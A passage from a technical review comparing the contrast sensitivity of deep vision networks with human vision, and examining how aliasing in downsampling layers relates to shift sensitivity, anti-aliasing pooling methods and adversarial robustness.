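ImageNet has no label for a faint grating, so a classifier's answers do not show whether it has detected one. In *Human Perception in Computer Vision*, Dekel (2017) therefore measured the average change in each layer's signals between a plain grey picture and gratings of varying contrast and frequency, using VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional classifier. For each combination of contrast and frequency, he averaged over 250 gratings with random orientations and positions.

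Faint gratings caused the largest changes at middle frequencies. At high contrast, the last layers responded about equally at all frequencies, which resembles human contrast constancy. Dekel then found the contrast needed to produce a fixed response at each frequency, which is closer to how researchers measure human thresholds. These contrasts explained 94 per cent of the variation in the human data at the last layer and 96 per cent at the first, so a good fit to the human curve does not require much processing.

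Dekel also tested masking in photographs. Observers had judged the least noise they could notice in each of 1,080 overlapping pieces of photographs. How much the noise changed VGG-19's signals explained 60 per cent of the variation in these thresholds, as much as a detailed model of human vision did. The contrast of the photographs explained only 27 per cent, and the agreement between people suggested that no model could explain more than 84 per cent.

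Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner (2018), in *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?*, tested eight classifiers on 50,000 ImageNet photographs at eleven contrast levels. Four kept most of their accuracy down to 40 per cent contrast, roughly where human accuracy starts to fall. One of these four, Inception-V3, kept most of its accuracy down to 15 per cent.

These four had at least two convolutional layers before the first max-pooling step, which keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood. The other four had one. In the tolerant networks, contrast affected the layer just before pooling most and later layers less, so the researchers suggested that this layer absorbs the variation in contrast. But three of the four tolerant networks were versions of VGG, so some other feature of that family could explain the result.

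### Networks that restore pictures

Li and colleagues tested Atick's idea with convolutional autoencoders, networks that take in a picture and output another picture. They trained some to remove blur and noise like those in the eye, and others on different tasks. Because the output is a picture, they could show a network a grating and divide the strength of its response by the strength of the input. This ratio fully describes how a linear network affects the grating's strength, but in a nonlinear network it can vary with contrast.

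The networks trained to remove blur and noise developed human-like curves, but those trained to correct for the colour of the lighting or only to reproduce their input did not. This fits the calculation above. Copying the input perfectly requires the same gain at every frequency. Undoing blur requires amplifying fine detail, while removing noise requires weakening the components that noise dominates, so doing both can favour the middle frequencies.

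The best simple network differed from the human curve by about 11 per cent of its peak value. For some tasks, deeper networks performed better but matched the human curve less closely, so good performance does not guarantee a human-like CSF.

The study does not show that the networks have the same detection thresholds as people. The researchers scaled the networks' curves to fit the human data, so the error measures differences in shape but not in overall sensitivity. Also, the ratio of output to input measures how strongly a network passes on a grating, not the lowest contrast it could detect.

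### A trained readout

Akbarinia, Morgenstern and Gegenfurtner (2023), in *Contrast sensitivity function in deep networks*, used a procedure closer to a human experiment. In a two-alternative forced-choice test, an observer sees two pictures and must choose the one with the grating. A trained network has no output for this choice, so the researchers froze its weights and trained a linear classifier on its internal features to choose the higher-contrast picture from pairs of natural images. They then tested the classifier on pairs in which only one picture contained a grating, and varied the grating's contrast, frequency and orientation.

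Akbarinia and colleagues tested the contrast sensitivity of 240 networks trained on several tasks. For black-and-white gratings, sensitivity plotted against frequency formed an inverted U, like the human curve. For coloured gratings, it was highest at low frequencies, as it is in people. Networks trained on low-level tasks, such as removing noise or reproducing a picture, matched people best, but human-like curves also appeared in networks trained to find edges or recognise objects. Every architecture produced these curves, some in early layers and others in middle or late layers. The researchers conclude that deep networks model the human contrast sensitivity function faithfully.

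Their finding that networks trained to reproduce pictures have a human-like CSF may be compatible with Li and colleagues' results, despite the apparent contradiction, because the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues measured the output, where a network could reproduce every frequency equally well even if its internal features respond most to middle frequencies.

Cai and colleagues object that a classifier trained to compare contrast introduces its own bias. This could happen because most of the contrast in a photograph comes from coarse structure. Lowering a photograph's contrast weakens all its frequencies together, so the classifier can succeed by using whichever features change most, and it may give little weight to those that respond to fine detail. It would then detect fine gratings poorly even if the network's own features responded strongly to them. Part of the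 sensitivity curve's human-like shape could therefore come from the photographs used to train the classifier.

Measured sensitivity can depend heavily on the detector. *A convolutional neural network reaches optimal sensitivity for detecting some, but not all, patterns* (2019) trained a whole ResNet-18 to detect gratings in simulated sensor noise. Its sensitivity was on average 2.9 per cent below that of an ideal observer, at frequencies up to the Nyquist limit. A support vector machine, an older and simpler classifier, was 63 per cent below the ideal on the same task. Low measured sensitivity can therefore result from a weak detector even when the information is present.

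Still, bias in the readout cannot explain all of Akbarinia and colleagues' results. They trained every readout on the same kind of task, without any gratings, and the curves still varied with what the underlying network had learned. A more serious difficulty is that the best match can occur in any layer, and searching several layers of each network makes it more likely that at least one will match the human curve by chance.

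### Comparing features directly

Cai and colleagues avoided a readout by comparing a network's features for two pictures, one with a pattern and one without. They tested image encoders, the parts of a model that turn a picture into a list of numbers. If $F_T$ and $F_R$ are the lists for the test and reference pictures, the difference is the angle between them, scaled to run from 0 to 1:

$$S_{ac}=\frac1\pi\arccos\left(\frac{F_T\cdot F_R}{\|F_T\|\,\|F_R\|}\right)$$

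The 45 models in the paper's results table are 43 encoders (including versions of CLIP and DINOv2), an image-quality metric built to imitate human vision, and a baseline with no encoder. Six of the nine tests covered detection and varied the pattern's frequency, colour, brightness or size. Two covered masking, and one covered contrast constancy.

The human data for the detection tests came from castleCSF. If a model's thresholds matched people's, its angle should be the same at every point on the human threshold curve and should grow as the contrast rises above it. The researchers multiplied the human threshold contrasts by factors between one half and two, and scored each model by the rank correlation between these factors and its angle. A score of 1 would mean that the angle always increased with the factor, whatever the frequency.

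None of the encoders followed the human detection curve. DINOv2 and the encoder from Stable Diffusion, an image generator, were roughly band-pass, but the Stable Diffusion encoder lost far more sensitivity at low frequencies than people do. The plotted version of CLIP responded irregularly across frequencies. Many encoders were less sensitive to low frequencies, and the researchers suggest that training taught the encoders to ignore gradual changes in lighting.

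The networks matched people best on masking tests, which measured how much contrast a pattern needs to be detectable on top of another grating or noise. People need more contrast as the background gets stronger, and the responses of DINOv2 and CLIP followed roughly the same slope. Cai and colleagues think networks learn masking more readily because photographs are full of overlapping textures but rarely contain a barely visible pattern on a blank field.

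However, the masking tests provide little evidence about frequency, because each used a test pattern of a single frequency, 2 cycles per degree in one and 1.2 in the other. Ashraf and colleagues note that human masking follows a common rule across frequencies once contrast is expressed relative to the detection threshold. A network could match human masking at one frequency and still have the wrong detection threshold at others.

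To test contrast constancy, the researchers looked for the contrast at which each grating produced the same angle as a reference grating of 5 cycles per degree. Only DINOv2 and CLIP roughly followed the human data, and both responded too weakly below 1 cycle per degree. Across all nine tests, DINOv2 came closest to human vision. Neither a model's size nor its performance on its original task seemed to determine how human-like it was.

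### Choices that favour agreement

Cai and colleagues tried several distance measures and chose the angle because it agreed best with the human data. They likewise chose the formula for contrast matching that gave the best contrast constancy. These choices strengthen their negative result, since no encoder followed the detection curve even with a favourable measure, but weaken the positive results for masking and constancy, which might look less impressive with another measure.

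The angle also ignores changes in the overall strength of the features. If a grating made every feature 10 per cent stronger, the angle would be zero, although a later layer could easily detect the difference. Some encoders gave an angle of exactly zero for most patterns near the human threshold. If the researchers used 32-bit arithmetic, rounding could have caused some of these zeros, because the cosine of an angle below about 0.0002 radians rounds to 1.

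The comparison also depends on the assumed 60 pixels per degree. A different value would shift each model's curve relative to the human one, which could improve or worsen the match. It would not change the curve's shape, so an encoder that responds irregularly would still match poorly.

The baseline with no encoder raises a more basic problem. It appears to apply the same comparison to the pixels themselves, and it often did as well as a trained network:

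| Test | No encoder | Metric based on human vision | Best version of DINOv2 | Encoders better than no encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting grey gratings | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 9 of 43 |
| Detecting noise patterns | 0.46 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 17 of 43 |
| Masking by a grating | 0.51 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 17 of 43 |
| Masking by noise | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 24 of 43 |
| Contrast matching (error, so lower is better) | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 1 of 43 |

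The DINOv2 column shows the best score from eight versions on each test, and no single version was best on all of them. Even so, the high masking scores must come from the network's processing, because the pixels alone score much lower.

In contrast matching, however, only one encoder did better than the pixels. Ignoring how screens encode brightness, the angle between a uniform picture and the same picture with a grating of contrast $c$ is $\arctan(c/\sqrt2)$. This angle does not depend on the grating's frequency, so the pixels already have perfect contrast constancy. People have to compensate for the eye's blur to achieve constancy, but a network only has to preserve what is already in its input. Contrast constancy in a network is therefore weak evidence that it processes contrast as people do.

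A study of colour vision illustrates the same risk, that the test itself can produce a human-like curve. In a hue-cancellation experiment, an observer adds coloured lights to another light until the mixture looks grey. Textbooks treat the curves of the amounts needed as evidence that the brain codes colour in opposing pairs, red against green and yellow against blue. Vila-Tomás, Hernández-Cámara and Malo (2023), in *Psychophysics of Artificial Neural Networks Questions Classical Hue Cancellation Experiments*, obtained similar curves from a network whose output was identical to its input, and the match was best with the lights used in the classic experiment.

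### Asking a model whether it sees a pattern

A vision-language model can answer questions about pictures, so researchers can test it without a readout or a distance measure. Hernández-Cámara, Gomez-Villa and colleagues tested eight models this way in *Contrast Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025). The models had 2 to 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, InternVL, LLaVA and Magma families. The researchers showed each model noise limited to a narrow frequency band and asked whether the picture contained a pattern. They varied the contrast in 160 steps from 0 to 80 per cent, and used 10 pictures and 25 wordings of the question for each combination of frequency and contrast.

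For each frequency and wording, they fitted the share of "yes" answers at contrast $c$ with the curve

$$P(c)=1-e^{-(c/\alpha)^\beta}$$

The parameter $\alpha$ sets where the curve rises and $\beta$ how steeply. The threshold is the contrast at which $P$ reaches one half.

No model matched both the shape and the height of the human CSF. Correlation with the human curve, which measures similarity in shape, ranged from 0.31 for the larger Qwen model to 0.86 for the smaller one. But the smaller Qwen model also tied for the largest error in absolute sensitivity, 131.6. LLaVA had the smallest, 109.8. Four of the eight models had errors between 130.6 and 131.6. We would expect such similar errors if all four were far less sensitive than people, because the error would then depend almost entirely on the height of the human curve.

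The models' answers also depended on how the question was worded. Some of this variation is reasonable, because the questions used different words ("pattern", "design", "motif" or "noise"), and a person might agree that a picture contains noise but not a design. Answers from the InternVL 2.5 models varied most between wordings, while LLaVA's were more consistent. Consistency does not show that a model sees well, because a model that always answered "yes" would be perfectly consistent.

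That possibility points to a weakness of yes-or-no questions, which is that the answers depend on both a model's sensitivity and its willingness to say "yes". A model that readily says "yes" will appear to have a low threshold. The fitted curve cannot correct for this because it starts at zero, which is right only if the model never reports a pattern in a blank picture. A forced choice between two pictures, as in Akbarinia and colleagues' test, largely avoids the problem.

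Hernández-Cámara and colleagues also tested CLIP and SigLIP 2, which match pictures with captions but don't converse. They counted a pattern as detected if the model matched the picture more closely to a caption such as "an image with a pattern" than to "a flat image". Both models had higher and flatter curves than the conversational models. Cai and colleagues found irregular responses when they compared CLIP's features directly, so the measured curve again depends on the method.

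### What a human-like curve would mean for robustness

The eye's blur removes very fine patterns before the brain can respond to them. A network's threshold is only the contrast at which a readout reaches a chosen accuracy, a distance reaches a chosen value, or a model outputs "yes" half the time. Patterns below that contrast still pass through the network, and an attacker can combine many of them to change its output.

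A CSF is also an average over typical patterns, such as gratings with random orientations or samples of random noise. An attacker looks for the most damaging pattern, which can have a large effect even in a frequency band where the average response is small. The low-pass networks that Huang and colleagues trained relied little on fine detail, but attacks still fooled them almost every time.

A model's contrast sensitivity function (CSF) may be more useful for predicting the effects of random noise. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues tested two InternVL 3 models on pictures from ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. They either removed one frequency band or added noise to it, keeping the average change in pixel values the same for every band. Both changes reduced accuracy most at the frequencies where the model's CSF peaked. The paper calls the added noise adversarial, but the researchers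 generated it at random rather than optimising it to fool the models. They chose these two models because their CSFs were band-pass, so the relationship may not hold for models with flat or irregular curves.

Cai and colleagues found that encoders with more human-like masking and contrast matching tended to do better on ordinary vision tasks, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.8. The link was weaker for contrast detection, the part of the study that concerns the contrast sensitivity function (CSF). The comparison covered only DINO, DINOv2 and CLIP, which differ in their training data and methods, and did not measure resistance to attacks.

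In principle, a network with a human-like CSF could be harder to attack without people noticing. If its sensitivity rose and fell with human sensitivity, an attacker would gain no advantage by moving a perturbation to frequencies that people see poorly. But this would protect the network only if its overall sensitivity were also close to that of people. A network ten times as sensitive as people at every frequency would have a CSF with the same shape as theirs and would still react to patterns that nobody can see.

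## How downsampling turns fine detail into false coarse patterns

Most image classifiers shrink a picture as they process it. A standard ResNet halves the width and height five times, turning a picture 224 pixels wide into a grid 7 positions wide. Shrinking the picture saves computation and lets later layers combine information from distant parts of it. But if a step discards samples without first removing the finest detail, that detail reappears as a false coarse pattern, an effect called aliasing. Fine patterns that people barely see could therefore affect even layers that respond only to coarse structure.

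### Keeping every second sample

According to the sampling theorem, evenly spaced samples determine a signal completely if it contains only frequencies below half the sampling rate (the Nyquist limit). This limit is 0.5 cycles per pixel with one sample per pixel, and 0.25 with one sample every two pixels. Halving the width of a 224-pixel-wide image therefore lowers the limit from 112 to 56 cycles per image width.

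Networks usually do the halving with a strided convolution or a pooling layer. A convolution with a stride of two moves its kernel two pixels at a time, which gives the same result as moving it one pixel at a time and discarding every second output in each direction. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) splits max pooling into two similar steps, taking the largest value around every position and then discarding three quarters of the results.

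For a single row of values $x[m]$, a stride of two keeps $y[n]=x[2n]$. The spectrum of the shorter row is

$$Y(\omega)=\sum_n x[2n]\,e^{-i\omega n}=\sum_m \frac{1+(-1)^m}{2}\,x[m]\,e^{-i\omega m/2}$$

where the fraction equals 1 at even positions and 0 at odd ones. Frequency is in radians per sample here, so $\pi$ is half a cycle per sample, the highest possible frequency. Since $(-1)^m=e^{-i\pi m}$, multiplying by it shifts the spectrum by $\pi$, and the sum becomes

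$$Y(\omega)=\tfrac12\Big[X\big(\tfrac{\omega}{2}\big)+X\big(\tfrac{\omega}{2}+\pi\big)\Big]$$

The term $X(\omega/2)$ is the coarse half of the original spectrum, and $X(\omega/2+\pi)$ is the fine half, which downsampling adds to it. If the row has no detail above 0.25 cycles per pixel, the fine half is zero and downsampling loses no information. In two dimensions, each frequency in the smaller picture mixes four frequencies from the larger one, three of which are aliases.

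A wave of 0.4 cycles per pixel, for example, is too fine for a stride of two. Its values at even pixels are exactly those of a wave of 0.1 cycles per pixel:

| Pixel | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 cycles per pixel | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 cycles per pixel | 1 | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 | −0.81 | −0.31 | 0.31 |

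In a 224-pixel picture viewed at 60 pixels per degree, the fine wave has a frequency of 24 cycles per degree, which people can see only at high contrast. The false wave has a frequency of 6 cycles per degree, which they can see at much lower contrast.

Aliasing changes a pattern's frequency but not its strength, so a faint wave stays faint. It can still help an attacker hide a change. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba, 2022) illustrates this with a toy system that detects edges with a stride of two. The attacker alters the pixels that the stride keeps and can use the discarded pixels to make the change harder to see.

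The eye's optics blur the image before the retina samples it, which removes most of the detail too fine for the retina's cells to represent, at least at the centre of gaze. A single blur at the input would not protect a neural network in the same way, because the network's nonlinear steps create new fine detail after the blur. A rectified linear unit (ReLU), for example, cuts off the negative half of a wave and leaves sharp corners, which contain high frequencies.

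### Predictions that change with a one-pixel shift

Aliased patterns also move in the wrong way. If the wave of 0.4 cycles per pixel shifts one pixel to the right, the false coarse wave moves four pixels to the left. Wheels in films seem to spin backwards in the same way when the camera takes too few frames per second to follow them. A tiny shift of a picture can therefore rearrange the coarse structure that later layers receive.

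Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, measured the effect on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. Moving the crop window by one pixel changed the top label that VGG16, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121 gave to 5 to 14 per cent of the photographs. When the researchers shrank the photographs, placed them on a black background and moved them by one pixel, 11 to 29 per cent of the labels changed. They had not searched for shifts that would fool the networks.

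They also prove when a shift should make no difference. Suppose that a feature's response $r(x)$ has no frequencies too high for the positions $x_i$ that a layer keeps. The kept samples then determine the whole response through some interpolating function $B$:

$$r(x)=\sum_i B(x-x_i)\,r(x_i)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \sum_x r(x)=K\sum_i r(x_i)$$

Here $K$ is a constant. Apart from edge effects, the total on the left stays the same when the picture shifts, so the total of the samples does too. Many networks average their last feature map before choosing a label, so small shifts would not change their answers. But if the response is too sharp for the sampling grid, the total of the samples depends on whether the feature falls on a position that the layer keeps.

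To check this, Azulay and Weiss trained a CIFAR-10 network without downsampling. Shifting the image had no effect on its answers, and it was about as accurate as a similar network with downsampling, at roughly 80 per cent. This is strong evidence that downsampling causes the sensitivity to shifts.

One-pixel shifts hardly ever changed the labels the networks gave to photographs that closely resembled the training set, but they changed the labels of the most unusual photographs almost 30 per cent of the time. Training had included randomly placed crops, so the networks had apparently learned to tolerate shifts, but only in familiar kinds of picture.

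### Whether networks learn to prevent aliasing

A convolution can blur, so a network could learn to remove fine detail before each downsampling step. Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, looked for such filtering in a ResNet-34 trained on ImageNet by comparing the spectrum of the network's internal signals just before and after each step. They counted a component as aliased if a frequency that did not belong there contributed more than a tenth of the strongest component's strength. Roughly half of the components were aliased, and the share was almost the same for correctly and incorrectly classified pictures.

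Aliasing does not necessarily destroy the information that a network uses. Ribeiro and Schön trained ResNets to identify the frequency of a grating from 400 possibilities. The two downsampling steps in these networks should have made many gratings indistinguishable, but the ResNets did better than fully connected networks that never downsample. When the pictures were noisy, adding channels helped but adding layers did not. The researchers suggest that a network can recover the original frequency by comparing channels, even if every channel is aliased.

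A kernel must be at least two pixels wide to weaken fine detail more than coarse structure, so a network cannot learn this filtering where its kernels are only one pixel wide. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) points out that ResNets use one-pixel-wide kernels when they downsample in their skip connections, which carry signals past a group of layers.

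### Patches in vision transformers

A vision transformer downsamples in one large step. With patches 16 pixels wide, its first layer is a convolution with a stride of 16, because it applies the same weights to every patch. A picture 224 pixels wide is reduced to 14 samples across, so any detail finer than 7 cycles per image that a channel's weights let through is aliased into a coarser pattern.

However, this step doesn't necessarily lose information. A colour patch of this size contains 768 pixel values, and the base-size model also represents it with 768 numbers, so later layers could in principle reconstruct the fine detail. But shifting the image by one pixel still changes the content of every patch, and the network has to learn that the original and shifted images show the same thing.

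Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, tested whether training on huge datasets teaches networks to do this. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs and shifted the cropping window by one pixel, either at random or in whichever direction was most likely to change the result. They also used each network's features to find the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class, and checked whether a shift changed which picture came out. The last network in the table, AFC, is a convolutional network designed to avoid aliasing:

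| Network | Label changes, random shift | Label changes, worst shift | Most similar picture changes, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 34.4% |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6% | 14.6% | 43.0% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 37.6% |
| AFC | 1.0% | 2.7% | 10.2% |

Large-scale training did not remove the problem. OpenCLIP's labels were no steadier than ResNet-50's, although the similar picture it retrieved changed less often. DINOv2 was about as steady as ConvNeXt-L, a newer convolutional network. The paper's headline figure, that a one-pixel shift significantly changes the representation of about 40 per cent of pictures, refers to the search for similar pictures, and labels changed much less often.

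AFC was the most stable but was less accurate than DINOv2 (75 against 84 per cent). AFC's design guarantees the same answer when pixels that leave one side of the picture re-enter on the other. A real camera movement brings in a new column of pixels instead, which probably causes most of the remaining changes in its answers.

Shifman and Weiss also made DINOv2's answers steadier when a picture is shifted, without reducing the network's aliasing. Their method scores every possible smaller crop of a picture and passes only the highest-scoring one to the network. A shifted copy usually contains the same winning crop, so the network receives identical pixels. Even when a fixed random filter supplied the scores, the worst one-pixel shift changed which picture ranked as most similar only 5 per cent of the time, and accuracy fell by 1.5 points.

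### Blurring before discarding samples

The textbook remedy is to blur a signal before downsampling it. Zhang applied this to max pooling by adding a small blur between taking the maximum at every position and discarding some of the results. In his example, ordinary max pooling with a stride of two turns the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 into 0, 1, 0, 1, but shifting the row by one pixel changes the output to 1, 1, 1, 1. With the blur, the two outputs are much closer: 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75.

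On ImageNet, the blur raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 0.7 to 0.9 points, depending on the blur's width, and the network's labels for shifted copies of an image agreed up to 2.1 points more often. Doubling the number of layers raised accuracy by 1.2 points but agreement by only 0.6. The widest blur also cut the average error on ImageNet-C from 60.6 to 58.1 per cent, without adding trainable parameters. Zhang left adversarial attacks to later work.

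When Azulay and Weiss tested these blurred networks, one-pixel shifts still changed about 15 per cent of labels for shrunken photographs. They attribute this to the nonlinear steps. In their example, a single bright pixel passes through a blur with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and a stride of two. The result is either 0, 4, 4, 0 or 1, 6, 1, 0, depending on the pixel's position. The blur has worked in that both rows add up to 8. But if the next unit responds only to values above 5, it detects the pixel only in the second case.

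Vasconcelos and colleagues moved the blur to the downsampling step itself, and added it only where the existing kernels are too small to learn a low-pass filter. Zhang had put it after the nonlinear step that follows a strided convolution, which discards fine detail earlier than necessary. Combined with data augmentation, the modified ResNet-50 reached 78.8 per cent accuracy on ImageNet. It also improved on all 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C, including fog and contrast, where noise training tends to lower accuracy. AugMix improved accuracy on both noise and fog through augmentation alone, so only part of this gain is due to the filters.

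### Cutting off the high frequencies exactly

A small blur only weakens high frequencies, but FLC pooling, introduced in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022), completely removes those that the smaller feature map cannot represent. It takes the Fourier transform of each feature map, keeps only the central square of low frequencies, and transforms the result back. The downsampling itself then causes no aliasing.

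They tested it mainly as an aid to adversarial training that uses little computation. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes an attack in one step, so training with it takes far less computation than training with PGD, which uses many steps. But FGSM training can suddenly fail through catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes almost immune to one-step attacks but loses all resistance to stronger ones. They observed that aliasing inside the network increased at the same time.

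They then trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with FGSM and several kinds of downsampling. They tested the results with AutoAttack, a demanding combination of attacks, and allowed each pixel to change by 8 of 255 grey levels:

| Downsampling | Unaltered pictures | FGSM | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 90.4% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary, training stopped early | 82.9% | 61.7% | 3.8% |
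| Zhang's blur | 86.2% | 78.4% | 0.1% |
| Wavelet pooling | 85.0% | 64.2% | 5.9% |
| FLC pooling | 84.8% | 58.3% | 36.7% |

Only the network with FLC pooling kept much of its accuracy. Each epoch of its training took 1.26 times as long as ordinary FGSM training, while PGD training took more than four times as long. It is hard to tell how its accuracy compares with that of slower methods, because the AutoAttack column in the paper's comparison repeats the FLC network's PGD score.

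Most of the gain came from avoiding the collapse. On CIFAR-100, where no network collapsed, FLC pooling raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 11.1 to 15.4 per cent.

Cutting a spectrum off sharply, however, causes ringing beside edges in the picture. Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, call this a form of spectral leakage and found it in pictures that had passed through FLC pooling several times. Their ASAP pooling first multiplies the spectrum by a Hamming window, a smooth curve that fades out frequencies towards the edge of the spectrum.

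A later study repeated the FGSM experiment with three training runs per network. With a wide 50-layer ResNet, FLC pooling averaged 29.7 per cent accuracy under PGD, but the standard deviation was 11.8 points, so at least one run had probably collapsed. ASAP pooling reached 37.6 per cent with almost no variation. An 18-layer network much like the one in the earlier study did not collapse this time, even with ordinary downsampling. It scored 32.5 per cent, and neither method improved on that by more than 0.7 points. Aliasing therefore does not always lead to catastrophic overfitting, which depends on the training settings.

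### Treating the nonlinear steps as well

*Frequency Pooling* proposed another exact method, but according to its 2021 analysis, several such layers in a row may still not preserve shifts. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba therefore also changed the steps between the downsampling layers. A nonlinear step that is a polynomial of degree $d$ can raise the highest frequency in a signal by a factor of at most $d$, and a polynomial of degree four closely approximates a ReLU for typical inputs. They therefore enlarged and blurred each feature map before the ReLU to leave room for the new frequencies, then shrank it afterwards.

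The blurring changes were not enough under attack, so the researchers added the quantile ReLU. It raises all the values in a channel, where necessary, until at least 60 per cent of them are positive, so the ReLU does not cut those values to zero. On ResNet-50, the blurring changes alone gave much less robustness than they did with the quantile ReLU.

The modifications usually added 10 to 30 per cent to the training time, while adversarial training routinely added 200 to 300 per cent. The modifications' bigger drawback was lower accuracy, with ResNet-50 falling from 93.6 to 87.4 per cent on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures and from 66.6 to 48.5 per cent on TinyImageNet.

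### Does aliasing cause adversarial vulnerability?

If aliasing were the main weakness that attacks exploit, removing it should make an ordinarily trained network robust. In most of these tests it did not. The table shows accuracy under multi-step attacks for networks that had no adversarial training:

| Change | Network and data | Grey levels the attack may change | Ordinary | Modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
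| FLC pooling | 18-layer ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 1 | 7.2% | 10.0% |
| FLC pooling | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1 | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| ASAP pooling | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1 | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| Blur and quantile ReLU | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 2 | 11.7% | 61.7% |
| Blur and quantile ReLU | ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 8 | 0.0% | 5.7% |
| Blur and quantile ReLU | ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 2 | 4.0% | 21.8% |
| Blur and quantile ReLU | ResNet-50, TinyImageNet | 8 | 0.0% | 0.3% |

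On ImageNet, FLC pooling, an alias-free method, raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 36 to 59 per cent under a one-step attack that changed each pixel by a single grey level. The gain almost disappeared when an attack of the same size took more steps, which made networks with alias-free pooling misclassify almost every image.

The 61.7 per cent on CIFAR-10 is the best result for anti-aliasing as a defence. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba measured it against a 20-step PGD attack but did not test against AutoAttack. They argue that PGD is a fair test because their modified network is fully differentiable, so the attacker can compute its exact gradients. But exact gradients can still be a poor guide to the best attack, so a stronger attack might lower the figure. Besides reducing aliasing, the quantile ReLU makes the network more nearly linear, which could separately affect robustness.

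Their modifications worked better in combination with adversarial training. Adding them to adversarial training raised ResNet-50's accuracy on TinyImageNet from 26.3 to 47.1 per cent against the strongest $\ell_2$ attack, but lowered it from 18.8 to 15.5 per cent against the strongest $\ell_\infty$ attack, the kind used in training.

The effects of aliasing are also hard to separate from those of blur, because all these methods remove high frequencies from the network's internal signals, which would make it less sensitive to fine noise even if aliasing did no harm. Simply blurring the input raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 11.7 to 29.7 per cent in the two-level CIFAR-10 test, though it made no real difference on TinyImageNet. Vasconcelos and colleagues provide some evidence that blur is not the whole explanation, since performance got worse when they added filters where, in theory, none are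 needed. However, they tested only ordinary and corrupted pictures, not adversarial attacks.

The gains on corrupted pictures are larger, but their size depends on the comparison. ASAP pooling raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 40.8 to 50.8 per cent. The researchers had not trained the ordinary network in that test themselves, so differences in training could account for some of the gain. On CIFAR-10, where they trained every network with the same settings, ASAP pooling improved a ResNet-18's accuracy on corrupted pictures by 1.8 points.

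Aliasing and vulnerability are correlated. Grabinski and colleagues report from their earlier work that adversarially trained networks have less aliasing than ordinary ones. But the reduced aliasing could be an effect of robustness rather than its cause, because adversarial training makes networks less sensitive to fine detail, so less of it reaches the downsampling steps. Ribeiro and Schön found that a PGD attack only slightly increased the share of aliased components in their ResNet-34, and they doubt that aliasing is the main weakness the attack exploits. Their measure counts components above a threshold, so it could miss an attack that changes components that are already aliased.

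Attacking a network trained without downsampling, like the one Azulay and Weiss trained, would be one way to separate the two explanations. Such a network has no downsampling steps where aliasing could occur, and it needs no added blur. If it were as easy to fool as a similar network with downsampling, aliasing could hardly be the main cause.

A network that avoided aliasing would probably still be vulnerable to small changes in its input. The two-feature linear classifier described earlier never discards a sample, yet a tiny change to its faint feature is enough to fool it. Attacks can also use frequencies too low to alias. Guo and colleagues fooled an ImageNet network on every picture with patterns of up to about 14 cycles per image. In a standard ResNet, the first three halvings of resolution lower the Nyquist limit from 112 to 14 cycles per image, so patterns like these pass through all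 three as real coarse structure, which anti-aliasing filters are designed to preserve.

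## Whether changing frequency reliance makes models robust or more human-like

Adversarial training makes a network harder to fool and also makes it rely more on coarse structure. This shift might cause the robustness or just accompany it. To find out, researchers have to change a network's frequency reliance directly and then test it with adversarial attacks.

### Robust networks and coarse structure

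The main case that relying on low frequencies makes models robust comes from Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*. They began with a ResNet-18 trained to classify greyscale CIFAR-10 pictures and to match mouse primary visual cortex (V1) in which pictures it represented as similar. The smallest perturbation that made this network give a chosen wrong label averaged 3.1 of 255 grey levels, compared with 1.3 for an ordinary network.

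The perturbations against the mouse-guided network also had lower frequencies. Half of their energy lay below 10 cycles per image, compared with 14 for the ordinary network. If the energy were spread evenly over the spectrum, the halfway point would be at about 13.

Li and colleagues tested which frequencies the networks used to choose a label by making hybrid images, which combine the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another from a different class. Raising the cutoff frequency between the two adds more of the first picture to the hybrid, and at some point the network switches to that picture's label. The ordinary network switched at about 8.4 cycles per image and the mouse-guided one at 5.9, so the mouse-guided network needed less of the first picture to choose its label.

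A second network, a VGG-19 trained to classify TinyImageNet pictures and predict the responses of V1 cells in monkeys, fits the explanation less well. The smallest successful perturbation grew from 1.9 to 2.6 grey levels, but its halfway point fell only from about 20.2 to 19.6 cycles per image. The researchers suspect that monkey V1 encodes robust features that are not simply coarse. Relative to the pictures used in the recordings, monkey cells prefer patterns about six times finer than mouse cells do.

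The team then compared 17 CIFAR-10 networks, including seven with adversarial training and two trained to withstand corruptions. Perturbations against every robust network had lower frequencies than those against the ordinary networks. Networks with lower-frequency perturbations also tended to need larger perturbations to fool them.

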